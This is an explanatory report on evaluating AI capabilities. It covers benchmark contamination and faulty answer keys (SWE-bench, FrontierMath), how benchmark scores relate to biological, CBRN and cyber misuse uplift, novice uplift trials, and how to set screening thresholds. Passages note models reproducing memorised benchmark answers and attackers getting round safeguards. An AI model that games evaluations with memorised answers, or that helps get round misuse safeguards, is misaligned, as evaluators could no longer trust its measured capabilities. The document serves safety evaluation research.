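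OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, while another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three could reproduce details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, produced details of the bug report and the fix word for word. The examples are convincing, but OpenAI published no count of affected tasks, so nobody can use the result to correct old scores.

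On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. Others also switched, including the Center for AI Safety for its public dashboard (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). Top scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated check flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken.

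Marking errors can make a score on this benchmark too low or too high. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. It may have reproduced the original fix from its training data or happened to meet an unstated requirement. Some tests were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

Both benchmarks reused tests that programmers had written to check a particular fix, not to judge every possible solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. This costs more but addresses the cause directly.

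High scores make an audit cheaper because there are fewer misses to check. A model that scores 90% on a 500-item benchmark misses 50 items, and checking those at half an hour each would cost about $2,500 at $100 an hour. But checking only the misses won't reveal items that accept wrong answers, so the evaluator should also check a random sample of passes.

### FrontierMath Tier 4, from 5% to 97.6%

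FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original problems written by expert mathematicians. Tier 4, its hardest part, opened in July 2025 with 50 problems, some of which could take a specialist days. Epoch AI published two of them and kept the other 48 private. OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath's development, has 28 of those 48 problems and their solutions.

When the benchmark launched, the best model solved about 5% of the problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13%, or six problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*). In early 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. It solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI had seen and 55% of the other 20, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. This is the opposite of what we would expect if OpenAI's access to problems had helped, though the difference was not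 statistically significant.

The problems were less reliable. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). It released the corrected version on 12 June. For Tier 4, it fixed 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, two of them public (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this version, equivalent to 40 of the 41 private problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

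The rise from 5% to 97.6% therefore compares two different tests. A model that solved every sound problem in the original 50, and matched none of the faulty answers, would have scored 62%. But the correction can't explain most of the rise. At launch, the best model solved two or three problems. Even with credit for all 12 problems that Epoch AI later fixed, it would have solved about 15 of 43, or 35%.

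Memorization is also an unlikely explanation. At least 13 of the 20 problems that OpenAI couldn't see remain after seven problems were removed from the benchmark, and Astra missed at most one of them. Some of the progress did come from Epoch AI's decision in November 2025 to let models read and write ten times as much text.

The likely next test is far harder. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 problems that no mathematician had solved by August 2026. A proof-checking program marks the answers, so there is no answer key to leak or get wrong. Astra scored 3%, which would be two problems. With scores that low, the test is as poor at ranking today's models as a saturated one, but it leaves plenty of room for scores to rise.

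### Keeping a long comparison going

When one benchmark replaces another, progress can't be charted across the change unless some models have been run on both. The simplest solution is to run several models on the old and new versions under the same conditions. Epoch AI did this when it changed FrontierMath. After raising the limit on text, it reran a selection of recent strong models. When it found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, it re-marked stored answers for one and, for the other, reran every model that had scored over 10% (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). It also gave notable older models new scores on the June version. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch AI's posts, scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar.

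The overlap should include weak and strong models, because a correction may raise their scores by different amounts. These runs are best done early, before developers withdraw the older models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) extends this idea to many benchmarks. It uses the same kind of curve as item response theory but treats each benchmark as a single item with its own difficulty and slope. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, as long as chains of shared models connect the benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so the 17-point gap between GPT-6 Astra (167) and GPT-5 (150) in Epoch AI's September 2026 results has no meaning outside the scale.

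To see how the linking works, suppose Model A scores 80% on an old test and 20% on a new one, and both tests have a slope of 1. On the scale used for these curves, where 50% is zero, 80% is +1.39 and 20% is −1.39, so the new test is 2.77 units harder. Model B takes only the new test and scores 60%, which is +0.41. Adding 2.77 gives 3.18 on the old test's scale, or a predicted score of 96%. Model B can now go on the same chart as models that took only the old test.

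The result depends on several assumptions:

- One general ability explains most of the differences between models. A model with special training in biology could be much stronger there than its index suggests.
- Each test's difficulty stays the same. A new harness or a corrected answer key breaks this, so the analysis has to treat the revised version as a separate test.
- Scores can approach 100%. If faulty items hold a perfect model to 84%, the curve underestimates the best models.
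- The models that link the tests have honest scores on both. If Model A had memorised some answers, and its true score on the old test was 60%, the prediction for Model B would fall from 96% to 90%, although nobody had changed anything about Model B.

A scale that links several benchmarks is useful for tracking general progress over years, when no single benchmark lasts long enough. For a particular hazard, running the same models on two versions of a specialist test requires fewer assumptions.

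### What survives when the scores don't

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks are much better at ranking models than at measuring how good they are. His essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* draws mostly on image recognition, where researchers used the same public test sets for years against statistical advice. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Yet models ranked in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the far larger ImageNet. Researchers then built ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that resembled ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order again. But the accuracy figures didn't carry over, even between similar datasets.

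Corrections to language-model benchmarks fit this pattern. Correcting Humanity's Last Exam raised seven models' scores by 8 to 12 points but barely changed their ranking, and correcting FrontierMath had a similar effect.

Hardt is less confident about rankings of language models. Researchers trained the image models on the same data, but each language model has its own training data, so a weaker model may rank higher because its data prepared it better for the test. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. That seems fair for ordinary subjects, but for a misuse benchmark it would mean teaching every model the hazardous material. He also warns that when a benchmark combines models' rankings on many tasks, adding a weak model can change the order of the best ones.

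Even a reliable ranking gives a developer only part of the information needed to decide whether a model requires stronger safeguards. The developer also has to know how capable the model is, and in Hardt's account, benchmark scores measure that least reliably.

### A checklist for reviewing a benchmark

BenchRisk is a tool for reviewing whether a benchmark is reliable enough to base a decision on. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, studied 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways in which one could mislead its users, along with 196 precautions. They sorted the failures into five groups:

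| Group | What a reviewer asks |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Does it cover what the user cares about? |
| Intelligibility | Will the user understand the result correctly? |
| Consistency | Would another run give a similar result? |
| Correctness | Are the marks right? |
| Longevity | Will it still be reliable next year? |

Each failure gets a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1, and its risk is the product of the two. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like may gradually tune their models to it. This failure has a severity of 0.8, so its initial risk is 0.8. Restricting the runs cuts the likelihood to 0.3 and the risk to 0.24, and the benchmark gets the difference, 0.56, as points. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, gets these points, while WinoGrande, a freely available test of common sense, doesn't. All 26 benchmarks had significant risks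 in at least one group.

The list is more useful than the scores. The severities and likelihoods are expert estimates, and when five reviewers separately assessed one benchmark, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.53. Because the points are added together, several minor precautions can outweigh the lack of an essential one. McGregor and colleagues worked from public documents, so a benchmark could earn credit for a review process that had missed many wrong answers.

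A small team could review the 57 failures once a year, note which apply, and address the most severe first. For a private misuse test, the team could check early whether the answer key can reach the system under test, a failure McGregor and colleagues rate at 0.9 for severity.

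## What a score says about misuse, and which tests must follow

Suppose a benchmark has sound items that no model saw in training, and the evaluators run it carefully. The developer still has to decide what the score implies about misuse. A low score is much easier to interpret than a high one.

If a model fails questions about a subject even after testers have tried hard to get its best performance, it probably can't give anyone serious help with that subject. A model that answers them well may or may not be dangerous, because the questions might not cover what an attacker lacks, the attacker might not know what to ask, or the hard part might be something no written answer can supply. In biology, Ho and Berg likewise take a poor result as a good sign of minimal added risk and call a good result "highly ambiguous". The U.S. AI Safety Institute also warns that cheap early benchmarks may suggest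 a danger that more realistic tests don't confirm.

### The asymmetry in numbers

Imagine 100 models, 20 of which would give a low-skilled attacker real uplift. The developer doesn't know which 20, so before any test each model has a 20% chance of being one of them. Suppose that 95% of the models that give uplift score high on a benchmark, and so do 60% of those that don't:

| | High score | Low score | Total |
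|---|---|---|---|
| Models that give real uplift | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Models that don't | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| All models | 67 | 33 | 100 |

Of the 67 models with high scores, 19 give uplift, so a high score raises the chance from 20% to 28%. Of the 33 with low scores, only one does, so a low score cuts the chance to 3%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the same answer for a high score:

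(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 28%

The high score is weak evidence of uplift because 60% of harmless models also get one, and that share rises as models improve. If 95% of both harmless models and models that give uplift score high, then out of 100 models, 19 of the 95 high scorers give uplift. That is 20%, the same as the developer's estimate before the test. A low score is then equally uninformative, since one of the five low scorers gives uplift, which is also 20%.

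Weak elicitation mostly makes a low score less reassuring. Suppose the testers make one quick attempt, and high scores go to only 60% of the models that give uplift and 40% of the others. A high score still means about a 27% chance of uplift. But 8 of the 56 models with low scores now give uplift, so a low score means a 14% chance of uplift instead of 3%.

After one high score, high scores on two more benchmarks of the same kind may add almost no evidence of uplift, because a model with strong general ability tends to do well on all three. If the three results were independent, they would raise the chance of uplift to 50%, but in practice they aren't independent.

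All these percentages are invented. Measuring the real ones would take uplift studies on dozens of models with known benchmark scores, and only a handful of such studies exist.

### What developers were relying on in 2025

Ho and Berg's June 2025 review of eight developers found that benchmarks made up a large part of the biological testing that developers described. They counted only closed questions that a machine marks:

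| Developer and model | Benchmarks | All biological tests reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 10 |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 2 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 5 |

There is no meaningful figure for all eight, because Meta gave almost no details and the other four had published nothing on the subject.

The three most common benchmarks were WMDP, parts of LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). WMDP and LAB-Bench were already largely saturated, but VCT wasn't, since the best score at the time was o3's 43.8%. Anthropic had called VCT saturated because its model beat the expert baseline, which Ho and Berg think was a mistake. They are right, because experts average only 22% on VCT, so a model can score above them and still have plenty of room to improve.

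They also question what a high score on ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench that uses protocols with planted errors, would mean for misuse. The correct protocols are public, so an attacker could look one up instead of asking a model to find the error in an altered copy.

Ho and Berg concluded that existing tests didn't provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They were careful not to conclude that the models were safe, since the tests provided only limited information and the results made the risk plausible. They thought that settling the question would probably require physical trials in which people attempt the laboratory work.

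Since then, GPT-5.5 has scored 52.0% on VCT, and researchers have published a large laboratory trial and two studies of novices working on paper or on a computer. The new studies directly address what sceptics said the benchmarks left out.

### Hands, equipment and repeated failure

The sceptics mainly argue that laboratory work depends on skills people learn by doing. Ho and Berg call this *somatic* tacit knowledge, physical know-how that is hard to put into words. A written exam can't test it, and neither can an uplift study in which people only write plans.

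A second argument is that an attacker needs a suitable laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up without anyone noticing. Experiments also fail, so the attacker has to test, adjust and try again, and a chatbot can't do that physical work. The U.S. AI Safety Institute argues more broadly that serious harm usually comes at the end of a chain of tasks, that a model may help with only some of them, and that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk more than the model does.

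In a *New York Times* analysis summarised by the Greek news site enikos.gr, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, also thinks today's chatbots have a fairly limited effect on biological risk. He expects this could change as developers build models specifically for biological research.

Ho and Berg reply that virologists don't seem to consider physical skill much more important than the other obstacles. Some tacit knowledge is a matter of judgement, which a written test can partly measure. And many people already have access to a laboratory.

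Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (SecureBio, October 2026), arguing that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole protocol in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They point out that US colleges awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that even high-school students pick up laboratory skills quickly.

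Those numbers show that many people can learn the basics, but most of them had teachers and a working laboratory. The larger disagreement is over whether the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, as Jia and colleagues assume. If so, inexperience is a weak barrier, but the sceptics have a strong case if that route also needs judgement that takes years to develop. This is difficult to settle in public because a convincing demonstration would itself be dangerous.

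Automation could replace some manual skill. In work reported with *ABC-Bench*, an OpenAI model wrote a protocol that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA. The objection about equipment still applies, however, because an attacker would need the robot.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 to work through five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence modelled on producing a virus.

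Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the people assessing the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people in the model group (5.2%) finished the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the internet group's rate.

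The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. So the main result is poor evidence that the models gave no help.

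The other results weakly suggest a small benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked across four tasks. From all five tasks combined, the team estimated that models would multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main result.

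These results support both sides of the argument about physical skill. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells in eight weeks without a teacher, although experts had expected that task to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But about 94% of all participants failed to finish the core sequence, even though the organisers supplied the laboratory and its materials.

The trial could overstate the real risk, because participants didn't have to buy anything or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. It could also understate the risk, because a determined attacker might work for longer than eight weeks and use models more skilfully. Participants had four hours of training, and 40% of them never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. The models are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate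 of the worst case.

### Bad advice as well as clumsy hands

Some of the failures happened before any lab work began. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 SecureBio and RAND analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, examined the notebooks and chat logs from one of the tasks. That task began with choosing materials and a method, which people could do entirely on a computer.

Of the 77 people in the model group, 29 were using the right materials and the right method by their final attempt, and 12 completed the task, so the success rate for the practical part was 41%. The original study's figures gave a rate of only 21%, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. That rate was lower because the study recorded 56 people as having requested the right materials, including many who had requested wrong ones as well.

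The 41% may be too high an estimate for everyone, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, wrong advice clearly caused some of the failures that observers had blamed on inexperience. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, though better advice doesn't guarantee better laboratory work.

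The trial also shows that a high benchmark score can mislead. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their results on VCT, ProtocolQA and a set of questions about the same kind of DNA work, yet some of the best-scoring models of the time still gave novices wrong advice about it. One likely reason is that experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language and include everything the model needs, whereas a novice may leave out a crucial detail or fail to notice a bad answer.

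A benchmark builder could measure part of this problem with little effort by writing each item twice, once as an expert would ask it and once as a beginner would. If a model scored 70% on the expert version and 40% on the beginner version, the 40% would be a better guide to how much help a beginner would get.

### Novices who take the expert exam

Another way to close the gap is to give the benchmark to people instead of the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) did this with several mid-2025 models and eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people without a science background answered the question sets, alternating between having models and only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did the coding and longer tasks, each under only one of these conditions.

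On VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts without models scored 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, compared with 31.0% for experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time, so the comparison favors the novices.

Overall accuracy was about 5% for novices without models and a little over 17% for novices with them, so those with models got roughly three and a half times as many answers right. The study's headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. It is the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) for novices with models, divided by the same odds for novices without. The effect is large, but the question-set results depend on only ten people.

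On several question sets, the models scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with models scored 25.3%. A benchmark score can therefore overstate what a novice will achieve with a model. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, novices with models scored higher than the best model alone, 27.8% to 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues had to stop that part early because some participants found the questions online.

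Models gave no measurable help on a long virology task, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Everyone had received the key research paper beforehand. The researchers suggest this removed most of the advantage, because the hard part had been finding the information. If so, uplift depends heavily on what the attacker already has.

The two novice studies produced very different results:

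| Study and task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, VCT | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| Hong and colleagues, cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Hong and colleagues, core laboratory sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for physical work. That is the most natural reading of the table, but the studies also differed in their participants and tasks, and the wide interval in the laboratory trial is consistent with a substantial effect.

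### Expert-quality output without uplift

Planning studies fall between exams and laboratory studies. Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran a large one on a model that Amazon had not yet released, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In the study, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote attack plans for fictional scenarios but did not carry out any part of them.

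One group planned with the model from the start, and another with only the internet. A third began with the internet and revised its plans with the model on a second day. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

The team set its criteria in advance. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and cover at least 10% of the rating scale. It also had to appear both when people planned from scratch with the model and when they revised an existing plan. A separate criterion asked whether at least 10% of the model-assisted plans reflected instruction as good as an expert teacher's:

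| Type of weapon | Rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The model met the expert-level criterion in all four areas but gave material uplift in only one. The chemical and radiological ratings were almost identical, so a developer looking only at the quality of the model's instruction could not have told which area needed attention. A high benchmark score has the same weakness because it measures the quality of the answers, not how much they add to what people could find without the model.

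A model marked "No" in the last column may still have helped. The chemical plans, for example, improved in some non-scientific respects when people revised them with the model. Also, if a study had an 80% chance of detecting each of the two kinds of improvement, and the chances were independent, it would detect both only 64% of the time. But the team tested many ratings, and passing on any one of them was enough, which makes the rule more lenient.

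Amazon then trained the model further and tightened its filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that it no longer met the criteria when they tested it again. This is evidence that the safeguards worked against people like the participants. It doesn't show that the model lost the knowledge, or that a more skilled attacker couldn't get round the safeguards.

### Why cyber is easier to test

A cyberattack takes place on computers, so evaluators can test much more of it directly. They can build an isolated simulation of a company network, let a model try to take it over, and use software to check whether the model succeeded. The attacker doesn't need to learn any physical skills, and repeating the test mainly takes computing time.

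Success in the simulated network is much stronger evidence of danger than a high exam score. Suppose again that 20 of 100 models are dangerous. If 90% of those get through the network, and 10% of the others also do because the simulation is easier than a real target, then 18 of the 26 successful models are dangerous. A success raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 69%, while a high exam score raises it to 28%. A failure lowers it to 3%, about the same as a low exam score.

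An attacker can keep trying, so evaluators should report the chance of at least one success in several attempts (for example, pass@5). They also need enough runs to measure the success rate, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

A simulated network is still a proxy for a real one. It may have no staff who would notice an intruder, and the model may have memorized its weaknesses during training. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% to 39% on a rebuilt test of software weaknesses, which is a reason to check for memorization. A test in which the model works alone also doesn't measure how much it could help a skilled human. Evaluators therefore still need red teaming in cyber, but they depend much less on guesses about whether written knowledge will turn into action.

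### A cheap test first

Laboratory trials cost too much to run for every model. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an illustrative $25 an hour, their pay alone would come to about $566,000, compared with about $52 for the WMDP run costed earlier.

The practical solution is to test in stages. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a layered approach, and considers automated tests particularly useful as a "baseline or screening tool" alongside regular human review. For misuse, the stages would be:

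1. Run a cheap benchmark on every new model, with strong elicitation.
2. If the score is below the threshold, record it and stop, unless the model later gets new tools or training.
3. If the score is above the threshold, have experts probe the model and mark longer written answers.
4. If they find something worrying, run an uplift study with people like the attackers of most concern.

The second and later stages can be much more informative. Of the 67 high scorers in the first example, 19 gave real uplift. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 67 go straight to an uplift study that detects 80% of the models that give uplift and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag about 20 models, 15 of them correctly. A flagged model would then have a 76% chance of giving uplift, compared with 8% for a model that was not flagged.

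The two stages would miss about five of the 20 dangerous models, one at the benchmark and four at the study. An uplift study that finds no uplift therefore reduces the concern but does not eliminate it, especially if the study was small.

### Where to set the threshold

The average expert's score is a convenient threshold because it is already available, but it may be too high for assessing misuse. An attacker only needs advice good enough to get past the main obstacles, and a model can give that without being better than a specialist.

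Results from previous models are a better guide. If thorough follow-up studies of several models with scores up to 40% found no meaningful uplift, the developer could set the threshold at 40%. The developer should also allow for the margin of error. With a margin of ±6 points, a model that scores 36% should go on to the next stage because its true score could be above the threshold.

The choice then depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose the developer is considering three thresholds for the same 100 models:

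| Threshold | Dangerous models sent on | Other models sent on | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 55% | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| 40% | 19 | 48 | 1 |

Lowering the threshold from 70% to 55% sends 22 more models for follow-up studies and catches six more dangerous ones, or about one for every four studies. Lowering it again to 40% sends another 27 and catches three more, or one for every nine. If each study costs $500,000, the second reduction costs $4.5 million for each extra dangerous model caught. That is worth paying if releasing such a model without safeguards would cause more than $4.5 million of harm on average.

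A false alarm wastes the developer's money and time, and it may lead to filters that block legitimate biologists. The consequences of a miss are much harder to estimate. Most missed models would probably never contribute to an attack, but one that did could cause enormous harm. A miss is also worse for an open model, because the developer can't take back copies that people have downloaded. These differences favour a low threshold for the first screen, where reaching the threshold only triggers another test.

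Developers should write down the threshold before they see the score, as Gupta and colleagues stress. Otherwise, a company close to a release date can explain away a score of 43% when the threshold was meant to be 40%. Setting thresholds in advance was far from universal in 2025, when Ho and Berg found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no clear risk threshold for any individual biological test.

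### Anthropic's precautionary decision

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, although it had not established that the model required them. Its policy called for these protections on models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use CBRN weapons. Anthropic applied them as a "precautionary and provisional" step because it could no longer clearly rule out this risk the way it had for earlier models.

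Anthropic's approach puts the burden of proof on safety, so a 28% chance of uplift is too high to ignore, even though it would not justify action under a rule that demands proof of danger. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent the expected harm from a dangerous model. At a 28% chance, they are worth the money if that harm would exceed about $36 million.

Ho and Berg think Anthropic was largely justified, though they doubt that the tests showed real uplift. These judgements are consistent because a developer can reasonably guard against a risk it considers unlikely. They also note that Anthropic's exact decision process was rather opaque. An outsider could see that the company had been cautious, but not which result would have changed its decision.

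### When every new model passes

Once every new model scores above the threshold, the screen no longer saves any work. Raising the threshold just so that some models fall below it again would not reflect any change in the danger. If the developer chose 40% because weaker models had given no uplift, 60% isn't safe just because many new models score that high. A convincing study that found no uplift from a model scoring 60% would be a good reason to raise the threshold. The laboratory trial isn't strong enough for this, since its interval includes a large benefit.

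A harder benchmark can work as a screen again if it measures something that attackers need and some models still lack. It could ask questions in a beginner's words, or grade answers for completeness, since responses in the biothreat framework's pilot were usually accurate but often incomplete. Asking about more obscure facts would also lower scores, but it would do little to make the benchmark more relevant to misuse.

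Until such a test exists, the developer should assume that each new leading model needs safeguards and spend the testing budget on checking whether those safeguards work. The old benchmark is still useful for testing small models, which may score low, and for noticing when a cheap or open model reaches the level that once caused concern.

Developers could also share the expensive studies. Ho and Berg suggest running them every six months, for example, instead of for every release. If six developers each released three models a year, a trial for every release, each the size of Hong and colleagues', would cost about $10 million a year in participants' pay. Two shared trials a year would cost about $1.1 million. Each shared trial could use the strongest models available, as the 2025 trial did, and have enough participants to give a clear result.
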